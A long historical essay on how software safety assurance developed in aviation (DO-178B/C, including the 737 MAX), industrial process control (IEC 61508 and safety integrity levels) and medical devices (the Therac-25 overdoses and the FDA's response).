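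Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Tests derived from the code would tend to confirm its existing behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct. When requirements-based tests miss some code, the cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Rushby points out that MC/DC thus serves unstated purposes, such as forcing companies to write very detailed requirements. A company that replaced it with another thorough testing method could lose those benefits without noticing.

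*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, cites an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to a lack of published information about MC/DC.

### What DO-178C changed

DO-178B lasted almost two decades. Rushby cites a trend of flight software doubling in size every two years, which would make it about a thousand times larger after 20 years. Development methods changed too. In model-based development, engineers draw a model of the system and a tool generates the code. Formal methods let them prove mathematically that a program has a certain property. DO-178B allowed alternative methods in principle, but much of its wording called for a "test", so a company that had proved a property could still have to test for it.

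The committee for DO-178C first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reports that the committee was told to stay compatible with DO-178B wherever possible. It therefore corrected and clarified the main text and put most of the new material into separate documents. These cover software tools, model-based development, formal methods and object-oriented programming (building programs from reusable parts). Elliott recalls the object-oriented group as the "problem child", which had made little progress after two years and needed new people and a new direction.

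Regulators in the United States and Europe recognised DO-178C in 2013. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* sets out how companies may use their existing DO-178B processes even for new software, so they didn't have to start again. The committee spent most of its six and a half years fitting new techniques around a standard that the industry already trusted.

### One failure in a billion hours

The 10⁻⁹ figure in the Level A row comes from the phrase "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance explains as so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Dividing one failure among the lifetime flying hours of a 100-aircraft fleet and the potential kinds of catastrophic failure gives each kind a probability of roughly one in a billion per hour.

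European guidance reaches the same figure from accident records, as Rushby describes. The generation of aircraft before software had about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If an aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and new aircraft are to be no more dangerous than old ones, each condition can have a hundredth of that rate:

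10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Both derivations rest on round numbers, and the fleet calculation is out of date because it assumes 100 aircraft, while some modern types have thousands. A fleet of 5,000, each flown as much as those in the calculation, would accumulate 50 times the hours, so the same target would permit 50 times as many failures. The authorities nevertheless kept the figure as an aid to judgement. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

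### Rushby's puzzle

The failure rates don't obviously fit with the objectives, which concern whether the software is correct. Moving from Level B to Level A cuts the tolerable rate a hundredfold but adds only one objective, MC/DC, and more independent checking. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should support a lower rate of failure, and says the question has received little attention.

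One reply, which Bertolino and Strigini and, separately, Littlewood introduced, is to estimate the chance that the software is perfect. Perfect here means that it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. This differs from correct, because correct software meets its written requirements, while perfect software does what those requirements should have said. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but it is reasonable to think perfection more likely after Level A assurance than after Level B. Perfect software never fails, so for a single randomly chosen demand:

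P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

More evidence of correctness lowers the first term on the right, and so the bound on failure. Industries have been relying on different terms of the formula. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, set the first term to 1, and require enough testing to show that the second is below, say, one in 1,000. At 99% confidence, that takes about 4,600 failure-free tests. If they accepted that good development practice gave even a 90% chance of perfection, they could reach the same result by testing to one in 100, which takes about 460 tests.

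Aviation, by contrast, gives no credit for testing as a measure of reliability. It in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the second term is 1. DO-178B would then have to reduce the chance of imperfection to around one in a billion. Rushby doubts that it does, because software had contributed to several incidents on systems with far less than a billion hours of use, which suggests a failure rate nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour. Aircraft makers also test complete systems very heavily, which may keep the second term below one in 1,000. In that case, Level A assurance reduces the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000.

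The "probability of perfection" explains how the levels could work, but it doesn't show that the objectives are the right ones. Rushby inferred his figure of one in 10,000 from how aircraft have performed and a guess about testing, rather than calculating it from the 66 objectives. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C and found no reason for some objectives in either the text or its supporting documents. Committee members had generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another.

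### Whether it worked

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Software that warned of approaching terrain had also largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

This is good evidence that the aviation safety system as a whole worked, but weaker evidence that DO-178B itself did. Experienced companies and close supervision by aircraft makers may deserve much of the credit, and Rushby worried that outsourcing was eroding both. Companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about flaws mostly from incident reports. Some of those flaws were serious enough that Rushby wondered how they had got through. A clean record would also have to cover billions of flight hours to support the official target.

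Essentially all of the incidents came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. *Design for Validation* (1991) recounts an early case from 1983, when a United Airlines Boeing 767 glided without power for four minutes. The engine-control computer had run the engines at a relatively low speed to save fuel, as its designers intended, but this was dangerous in the conditions of that flight. Ice built up, the engines overheated, and the pilot had to shut both down.

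Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which Lala (2019) describes as a flight control law managed by the flight control computer. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights a single sensor gave a false reading, and the software followed its requirements and pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

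Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the rule against single failures, which a design that relied on one sensor could hardly have satisfied. The error was therefore in the safety assessment, which comes before DO-178 and sets the software's requirements and assurance level.

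Nine months before the first crash, Holloway and Graydon had described this weakness in general terms. DO-178C assumes that correct software is safe, which is justified only if a separate process has put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. A company that follows DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon added that some critics seemed unaware of how much the document depends on that separate process, and questioned whether the two could stay separate as software took over more functions.

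Whether the 737 MAX crashes break the record of 2011 depends on what counts as a software error. They don't count if the term means only code that departs from its requirements, but they are hard to exclude under DO-178B's glossary, which defines an error as a mistake in "requirements, design or code". The most defensible reading is that DO-178B has been very good at getting companies to build what they specified, but that passengers' safety also depends on the specifications being right.

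Rushby had suggested two remedies in 2011. One was to analyze the requirements mathematically for unsafe cases before anyone writes code. The other was to add a simple, separately assured monitor that checks for violations of the aircraft's safety requirements and shuts out a system that causes them. The FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagreed.

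## Programmable control in industry from 1969 to IEC 61511

Aircraft makers needed official approval for their software, but a factory owner could connect a computer to a machine without any approval, so few people in industry were under pressure to agree on how to show that such computers were safe. Britain's safety regulator published the first detailed guidelines 18 years after the first programmable controllers went into service, and the full international standard came 31 years after they did.

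### Relays, computers and relief valves

In the 1960s, relays controlled much of factory machinery. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes. Engineers wired relays together in panels so that, for example, a drill could start only after a clamp had closed. To change the sequence, they had to rewire the panel. A computer could do the same job, but Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs* puts the budget for an industrial computer in the mid-1960s at about half a million dollars, half of it for programming and debugging.

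The programmable logic controller (PLC) was a small, rugged computer built to control industrial machinery. General Motors tried three models in 1969. The first arrived in June and ran a gear-grinding machine. Another, the Modicon 084, arrived in November to replace relay panels, and electricians could program it in a notation that looked like a relay wiring diagram. Early PLCs cost $3,500 to $7,000. Plant managers were so wary of computers that suppliers avoided the word. By about 1972, factories had installed some 2,000 PLCs.

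Refineries and other process plants also used computers, but for many years did not rely on them for protection. Brazendale's *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995) reports that concerns about reliability kept computers out of direct safety roles. A separate relay circuit stopped the flow if a computer overfilled a storage tank, and a mechanical relief valve opened if pressure rose too far. Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* describes similar caution at nuclear plants, where designers kept safety functions on hard-wired equipment because it was unclear how to justify software. The lack of an assurance method thus delayed the most dangerous uses of computers.

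The start can therefore be counted from either the first use of programmable control or its first use in a safety role. The first use was in 1969, or a few years earlier if the big process computers count. The first use in a safety role is harder to date. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes computers increasingly carrying out safety functions during the 1980s. Brazendale, writing in 1995, treats the change as recent in the process industries, where computers had begun to manage burners, shut plants down in emergencies and detect fire and gas. So 1980 is an early estimate for industry as a whole, and the right year for process plants may be closer to 1990.

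### From a booklet to an international standard

In 1981 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issued a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, which pointed out that computer-controlled plant would require changes in the traditional approach to safety. HSE's 1987 guidelines explained how to make those changes. *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, by Brazendale and Lloyd, summarises the method. Engineers analyse the hazards, identify the systems that safety depends on, decide how dependable each must be, design it accordingly, then analyse the design to check that it is good enough. Sixteen checklists contained over 100 questions about software, such as whether someone other than its writers had checked the specification against the users' requirements.

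HSE soon decided that checklists weren't enough. A research project found that British companies' knowledge of suitable software techniques was patchy, so HSE proposed grading software by integrity level. It had not decided whether to have three levels or four, and its proposal made level 1 the highest. The international standard later adopted four, with level 4 as the highest.

Much of the software advice came from the European Working Group on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS), which drew its members from several industries. It began writing good-practice guidelines in the late 1970s (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010, *Safety and Assurance Cases*). The nuclear industry was the first to turn this work into a standard. Engineers in the United States, France and Canada had begun developing computers for reactor protection in about 1975. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began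 work on a software standard for such systems in about 1980 and published it as IEC 880 in 1986. Welbourne reports that no other document at the time set requirements for process computers with a safety role.

Other industries had several partial standards before they had a common one. Germany's VDE 0801 was still a draft in 1995, but the testing organisation TÜV was already using it to certify PLCs for safety work. German process companies had their own guideline, and the Instrument Society of America (ISA) published its S84 standard for the US process industry in 1996.

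Responses to HSE's 1987 guidelines had shown demand for a standard that any industry could use, and HSE led the IEC's work on one. Bell and Smith (1991), in *Overview of Draft IEC International Standard*, presented a draft at a conference that February. In 1995 Brazendale expected final publication in 1996 and 1997, but the seven parts came out between 1998 and 2000. The IEC had changed its numbering by then, so the drafts' "IEC 1508" became IEC 61508. The process industry's version, IEC 61511, followed in 2003, and the railway and car industries adapted the same approach.

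Wilson and Black (1997), in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, attribute most of the difficulties to non-technical causes: national differences in the law on risk, differences in practice between industries and in their relations with regulators, and fears that existing plants would have to meet the new rules. The software advice did not advance while the committees argued. Bloomfield and Bishop regard it as essentially an extension of the EWICS guidance, so companies reading the finished standard in 2000 were getting methods largely from the 1980s.

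No single disaster seems to have led to the standard. When the British government set up a working group on safety-related software in 1988, its stated motive was "a desire to anticipate and forestall hazards" rather than a need to deal with present dangers. The ILO Encyclopaedia, however, describes a background of poorly planned early installations, inadequate safety requirements and justified concern about people's competence.

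| Clock starts at | Years to first guidance (1987) | Years to full standard (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| First PLCs (1969) | 18 | 31 |
| Safety roles (1980 at the earliest) | up to 7 | up to 20 |

The guidance lag would fall to 12 years if the 1981 booklet counted as the first guidance, but the booklet mainly raised the issue. The US process industry waited 27 years for a standard, which ISA published in 1996. Process plants elsewhere waited 34 years if IEC 61511 is taken as the end point.

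IEC 61508 counts as a full standard because regulators and suppliers used it. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reports that it had replaced HSE's own guidelines in British practice and that manufacturers were selling products certified to it. Ladkin (2008) adds that HSE used it to judge whether a system had reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", the test in English law. The standard was voluntary, but a British company that ignored it would have had to explain to HSE why its approach was as good.

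### Failures built in before start-up

Much of IEC 61508 concerns management, which is unusual for a standard about electrical equipment. Brazendale justifies this with an HSE study of 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives some of the consequences, including a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases and a listing drilling rig. HSE described 12 incidents in detail and summarised the other 22. It assigned each incident a primary cause, according to the stage of the system's life at which the main mistake occurred.

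| Stage of the primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |

The first three rows add up to 22 incidents, so about 65% of the failures were built in before the system went into normal use. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives 60%, which fits the first two rows alone.

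A specification error caused an accident at a chemical plant with a computer-controlled reactor. The programmers were told that if any alarm occurred, the computer should sound it and leave all the controls as they were, but they were unsure what "as they were" meant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after a reactant had gone in, when the reactor needed more cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the cooling water at its low setting. While the operators investigated the oil, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve. The plant's designers had done a hazard study, but the people involved didn't understand what went on inside the computer.

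This program would have passed testing against its specification, as would the software in the Boeing 737 MAX. An installation error at another plant was also hard to find by testing. A missing ground connection made one circuit card respond to commands meant for another, but only under a particular combination of plant conditions. The fault went unnoticed for six years, until a valve opened by itself and released noxious gas.

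Brazendale warns that 34 incidents are too few for statistically significant results. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of failures built in before use could be between about 48% and 79%. They probably weren't, since a regulator hears mostly about failures that hurt or nearly hurt someone. The causes also depend on who assigns them. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002), in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, note that an engineer and a usability expert might analyse the same incident differently and both be right. They outlined plans for a successor study with more incidents, but HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the second edition of the original study, kept the 1995 analysis unchanged. Brazendale does cite other research in which specification errors accounted for most software faults, so the general finding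 is more credible than the exact percentages.

### The safety lifecycle

IEC 61508 organises assurance around a safety lifecycle, which runs from the first idea for a plant to the removal of its last safety system. The chemical reactor shows what the main phases are for:

1. Engineers define the plant and its limits, then analyse its hazards. They should find that the reactor can overheat if cooling stays low after a reactant goes in.
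2. They write the safety requirements. One might be that cooling must increase at that point, whatever other alarms are sounding.
3. They allocate each requirement to a computer, a relay circuit, a relief valve or some other protection.
4. They plan how to install, check, operate and maintain the protection, and then design and build it.
5. They install the system and validate it against the safety requirements.
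6. The plant's staff operate and maintain it. Anyone who wants to modify it must assess the effect on safety and return to the phase that the change affects.
7. The owner eventually takes the system out of service.

Each phase produces documents for the next, and someone verifies the work at every stage. The return to earlier work in phase 6 addresses the seven incidents that resulted from later changes. For example, an engineer who adds an alarm to the reactor has to go back to the hazard analysis and ask what the computer will do when that alarm sounds.

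The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether the system is safe enough. The assessor usually comes from the same company, but systems at the highest integrity levels may need one from an outside organisation.

### The four integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) sets a target for how often a safety system may fail. The figures below are from Wilson and Black's account of the draft.

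| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Probability of dangerous failure per year, for systems in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The middle column is for systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system. HSE's *Control systems* defines this as no more than once a year. The last column is for systems that act more often or all the time, and the published standard gives these targets per hour. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so the strictest target, 10⁻⁵ a year, is about 10⁻⁹ an hour, the same as aviation's figure for catastrophic failures.

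The level then determines how engineers must build and check the system. For hardware, the main choices are spare components, automatic self-checks and manual tests. In the 1995 draft, a single controller with weak self-checks could reach SIL 1 if staff tested it every month. With strong self-checks, it could go 48 months or more between tests at SIL 1, but needed a test every six months for SIL 2.

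For software, the standard relies on development methods. It recommends techniques more strongly at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Mathematical specification, for example, is "highly recommended" only at SIL 4. A company that departs from the recommendations has to justify this to the assessor.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a level

Suppose a company is designing a reactor whose control computer will let it overheat once every ten years on average. Without further protection, the reactor would burst and probably kill someone. The company and its regulator decide they can tolerate one such accident every 20,000 years. IEC 61508 doesn't set this figure, because its committees regarded tolerable risk as a matter for each country's law and policy.

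The reactor would overheat at a rate of 0.1 per year, and the tolerable rate of accidents is 0.00005 per year. An automatic shutdown system may therefore fail on at most this share of the occasions when the reactor needs it:

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

A shutdown system that can be allowed to fail on only 0.0005 of occasions, or one in 2,000, falls in the SIL 3 band. Now suppose the company also fits a relief valve that fails one time in 50. If the valve and the shutdown system fail independently, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail on 0.0005 ÷ 0.02 = 0.025 of occasions, or one in 40. That requires only SIL 1, which involves much less software assurance.

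The saving disappears if one cause can disable both protections. For example, sticky material from the reactor could block both the valve and the pressure sensor that triggers the shutdown. The draft standard therefore let designers combine the levels of separate safety systems only if the systems worked in different ways. In general, each system had to measure a different quantity and control a different one. Otherwise, designers had to analyse the common causes of failure and justify combining the levels.

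### Limits on what a company may claim

Companies are tempted to start calculations like this from the answer they can afford. If the company claimed that its control computer let the reactor overheat only once in 1,000 years, the shutdown system would be allowed to fail one time in 20, and SIL 1 would be enough even without the valve. Under the draft, therefore, no one could claim a dangerous failure rate below one in ten years for a control system unless they had developed that system under the standard too.

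It also ruled out claiming fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands for any single electronic safety system, however good its design. The 1995 version required more than a calculation from component data for SIL 3 or 4. The components had to have been used many times before in systems of similar complexity and in similar surroundings, with accurate records of their failures. This favoured older equipment, which seems to be what Brazendale intended in warning of the danger of "the numbers game".

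Nuclear plants show why the cap on a single system matters. Welbourne takes a target of one release of radioactive material in a million years and assumes that some faults can occur ten times a year. Reactor protection may then fail on no more than one demand in ten million (10⁻⁷). That failure rate is 100 times lower than the cap allows anyone to claim for one system, so the plant needs two systems that differ enough to fail independently. At Canada's Darlington plant, two computer systems with different hardware and software could each shut down the reactor. The claimed probability of failure on demand was about 10⁻⁴ for each, which gives 10⁻⁸ for both together if they are independent.

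The Canadian regulator decided to apply IEC 880 to Darlington's software when its development was already well advanced. The designers then had to rewrite the requirements in formal logic, analyse the code for both systems and demonstrate about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. By the formula for failure-free testing, 10,000 successes support a failure rate of at most one in about 2,200 at 99% confidence. The claim of one in 10,000 therefore rested partly on the analysis and on the quality of the development work.

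### Can anyone check compliance?

In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) found more than 250 software standards but no evidence that any was effective. They were more concerned that the wording of the standards made their effectiveness impossible to determine. A draft of IEC 61508, for example, required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable". Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a program met this requirement, and a developer couldn't know in advance what would satisfy them.

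Fenton and Neil contrast this with the British standard for pushchairs, which had 28 requirements. An assessor could check all of them objectively, and 11 concerned how the finished pushchair performed. A British defence standard for software had 115 requirements, of which 88 concerned the development process and none concerned how the finished software performed in use.

Fenton and Neil suggest rewriting vague requirements so that at least the check is objective. A standard could require one line of comments for every four lines of code, or have a qualified reviewer spend three hours on each module and score its readability from 0 to 4. But a programmer can meet a quota with useless comments, and they acknowledge that an objective check doesn't make the requirement objective. They also grant that IEC 61508 was clearer than most software standards, and that an immature discipline has some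 excuse for subjective requirements.

Their more serious objection is to the integrity levels. A SIL is a probability of failure, but the standard recommends techniques without evidence of how much each one lowers that probability. The assessor has to judge the effect and doesn't have to record the reasoning. Rushby later raised the same problem with aviation's software levels.

Some of the standard's vagueness was deliberate. Wilson and Black had explained a year earlier that committees settled many disputes by choosing words that let companies meet a requirement in several ways. Without such wording, there might have been no international standard. It also left room for new methods. Bloomfield and Bishop argue that highly prescriptive rules become outdated and can eventually prevent companies from adopting better practice.

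The other defence, from the ILO Encyclopaedia, is that standards specify methods because software failure is so hard to quantify. This is more convincing for aviation than for industrial protection systems, whose targets are much easier to test. Showing with 99% confidence that a system meets the upper limit for SIL 1 takes only about 45 failure-free trials. Each higher level takes roughly ten times as many, so SIL 4 needs about as many as engineers ran for Sizewell B. The trials would have to resemble real emergencies, and engineers would have to start them again after any change to the software. Still, a standard could reasonably have required such tests at the lower levels, which would have given Fenton and Neil some of the product requirements they wanted.

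Bloomfield and Bishop prefer a safety case and criticize IEC 61508 for not requiring one. Britain's offshore oil industry had moved to safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, and a 1997 British defence standard was the first to require one for software. Bloomfield and Bishop have a stake in this, because their consultancy, Adelard, drafted that requirement and sells software for writing safety cases. A safety case would show the reasoning that Fenton and Neil found missing, but an assessor would still have to judge whether the argument was sound.

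The standard spread despite these criticisms. *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) describes it as becoming a key international standard in many industrial sectors, with a revision under way.

### Security, a second lag

The calculations behind integrity levels assume that failures are accidental. Someone who breaks into a plant's computers can cause a dangerous condition far more often than the designers expected and disable the protection at the same time. In the reactor example, the control computer and the shutdown system might then fail together, and only the mechanical relief valve would be out of the intruder's reach.

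The first PLCs had no outside connections, so the risk of cyberattack grew as companies linked plants to other networks. The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, addressed this risk only lightly. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reviews the relevant clauses, under which a company "should" analyse the threat if a hazard analysis finds that a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable. This is a recommendation, since standards use "shall" for requirements. For guidance, the clauses refer to IEC 62443, a separate series on the security of industrial control systems.

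Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was a malicious program that got into a carefully guarded Iranian nuclear facility and interfered with its centrifuges. It showed that isolating a plant from outside networks was not enough to protect its controllers. IEC 62443 was then only partly complete. A part on managing security came out that year, and the part with graded technical requirements for whole systems followed in 2013, 44 years after the first PLCs. That figure greatly overstates how long plants were exposed, but there is no clear date for when they became widely connected.

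IEC 61511 caught up in 2016, when its second edition required companies to assess the security risks to their safety systems and design those systems to withstand the risks they find. HSE published detailed guidance in March 2017. Later that year, investigators found malicious software, since named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Unlike Stuxnet, which had interfered with production equipment, Triton targeted the computers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers did shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt.

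*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that the security clauses in both standards are insufficient, since IEC 61508 requires no specific security measures and IEC 61511 requires access controls without specifying who should have access. Security is also harder than functional safety to settle with a fixed standard, because an attacker can read the standard and look for what it leaves out.

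## Medical device software from Therac-25 to IEC 62304

The maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, dropped many of the hardware safeguards of its earlier models and relied on software, whereas process plants mostly kept their relief valves when they adopted computers. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, came out in 2006, and people in the industry often present it as a response to those accidents.

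### A machine that relied on its software

In the 1970s the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) worked with a French partner on two radiotherapy machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older designs with a minicomputer added. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the computer only added convenience, since the hardware could work without it and kept its usual safety features. Work on the Therac-6 program began in 1972, so 1975 is a reasonable round date for the first use of computer control in treatment machines.

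AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. It went on sale in late 1982, and clinics were treating patients with it by 1983. The machine could treat with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target that converted it into X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

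The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL relied mainly on software in the Therac-25. Medical devices were therefore using software for safety by 1983 at the latest. Other, less publicized devices may have done so earlier.

AECL had little evidence that the software was safe. One programmer wrote it over several years, partly from Therac-6 code, and apparently left very little documentation. A manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant hours of use. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, it would show with 99% confidence only that the mean time to failure was at least about 590 hours. Yet in its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. The analysts counted only hardware faults, excluding programming errors on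 the grounds that testing had reduced them.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. The doses below are estimates, because the machine's monitors could not measure such a concentrated beam.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
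| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications |

After the first accident, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the second accident, the engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. AECL redesigned that part of the machine and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", but it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the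 cause.

This claim did further harm at Yakima, where a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985. The hospital's staff investigated a heating pad as the cause and later explained that they had ruled out an overdose because of AECL's figure. AECL also wrote to them that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. After the first Tyler accident, according to the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff again denied knowing of any overexposure and suggested an electrical fault.

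Each hospital therefore believed it was investigating a unique event. US rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A congressional watchdog later found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the cause after the second accident there. He took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what had happened. After many attempts they got the same error message, "Malfunction 54", and discovered that it depended on how fast the operator edited the prescription. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that the typing had to be quick.

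### Two errors in the program

The Tyler error was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the timing of tasks running side by side. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's description, which leaves some questions open. In outline:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and moved to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
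2. The program began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
4. The program checked for edits only during the first part of this wait, because one routine cleared a marker too early. It missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate task did read the new entry and set the turntable for electrons.
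6. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready". The operator turned on the beam, and the settings for the two modes were now mixed.

The dose monitor was overloaded and showed far too little radiation, 6 units instead of the 202 requested. So in the March accident the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the patient was hit again while trying to get off the table. Pressing "P" was normal practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the operator's manual didn't explain the malfunction codes.

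The Therac-20 had the same software error. A physicist at a training centre in Chicago had noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, the physicist traced the blown fuses to the unusual ways in which students edited the prescription. Unlike the Therac-25, the Therac-20 had an independent hardware backup that kept the beam from turning on, so years of the same mistake had only blown some fuses.

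The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a test routine that added one to a counter. If the counter held any value except zero, another routine checked that the turntable was in position. The counter occupied a single byte, which holds values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of these passes, while the turntable still held a mirror used for positioning patients. The beam came on at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place.

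If operators pressed the button at random moments, about one press in 256 would have coincided with a zero. A tester unaware of the error would have needed about 1,200 presses, with the turntable in the wrong position each time, for a 99% chance of seeing it. AECL fixed the error with one simple change, setting the variable to a fixed number instead of adding to it. Nobody established which errors caused the first three accidents.

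### What the regulators could require

For devices like the Therac-25, the law required only "pre-market notification" to the FDA, not the kind of approval the FAA gives an airliner. The maker had to show that the device was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market, so a machine that relied on software could qualify by resembling machines that relied on hardware.

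The FDA had more power once something went wrong. Under a law on radiation-emitting products, it could declare the machine defective, make AECL notify its customers and reject a corrective plan. It declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986, three weeks after the second Tyler accident. AECL had already told hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch contacts. The FDA rejected this notice because it described neither the defect nor the hazard.

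Agreeing on a permanent repair took more than a year and five revisions of the plan. AECL's first submissions contained no test plan for the software, and a later set of test results appeared to show that the repair didn't work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. Hospitals were still using the machine during these negotiations when the January 1987 overdose happened. An AECL manager acknowledged that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it.

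Canadian regulators had come closer to the answer in November 1985, when they asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended. They also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate fault. AECL didn't install the device, and cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. The December 1985 overdose and the last three in the table came after that request.

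In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25. An FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. Leveson and Turner report that the FDA therefore insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable along with the software corrections. This was a sensible response to the lack of an assurance method, because an interlock protects patients from software errors that nobody has found. Routine treatment resumed that August.

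### From a draft policy to a full standard

In September 1987 the FDA published a draft policy on which computer products it would regulate as medical devices. It proposed to exempt some software if a competent professional could step in before the output affected a patient. The draft gave makers no method for showing that software was safe, and the FDA never finalised it.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 addressed two weaknesses that the Therac-25 had exposed. It required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, and it gave the FDA authority to regulate how companies design devices as well as how they manufacture them. Other failures, notably of artificial heart valves, had also pushed Congress to act.

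In 1991 the FDA issued guidance for its own reviewers on computer-controlled devices. It graded software by "level of concern", based on the harm a failure could cause, and listed the documents reviewers should expect at each level. This is the best candidate for the first guidance on medical device software. Companies could use it to prepare their submissions, although it covered what to submit more than how to develop the software.

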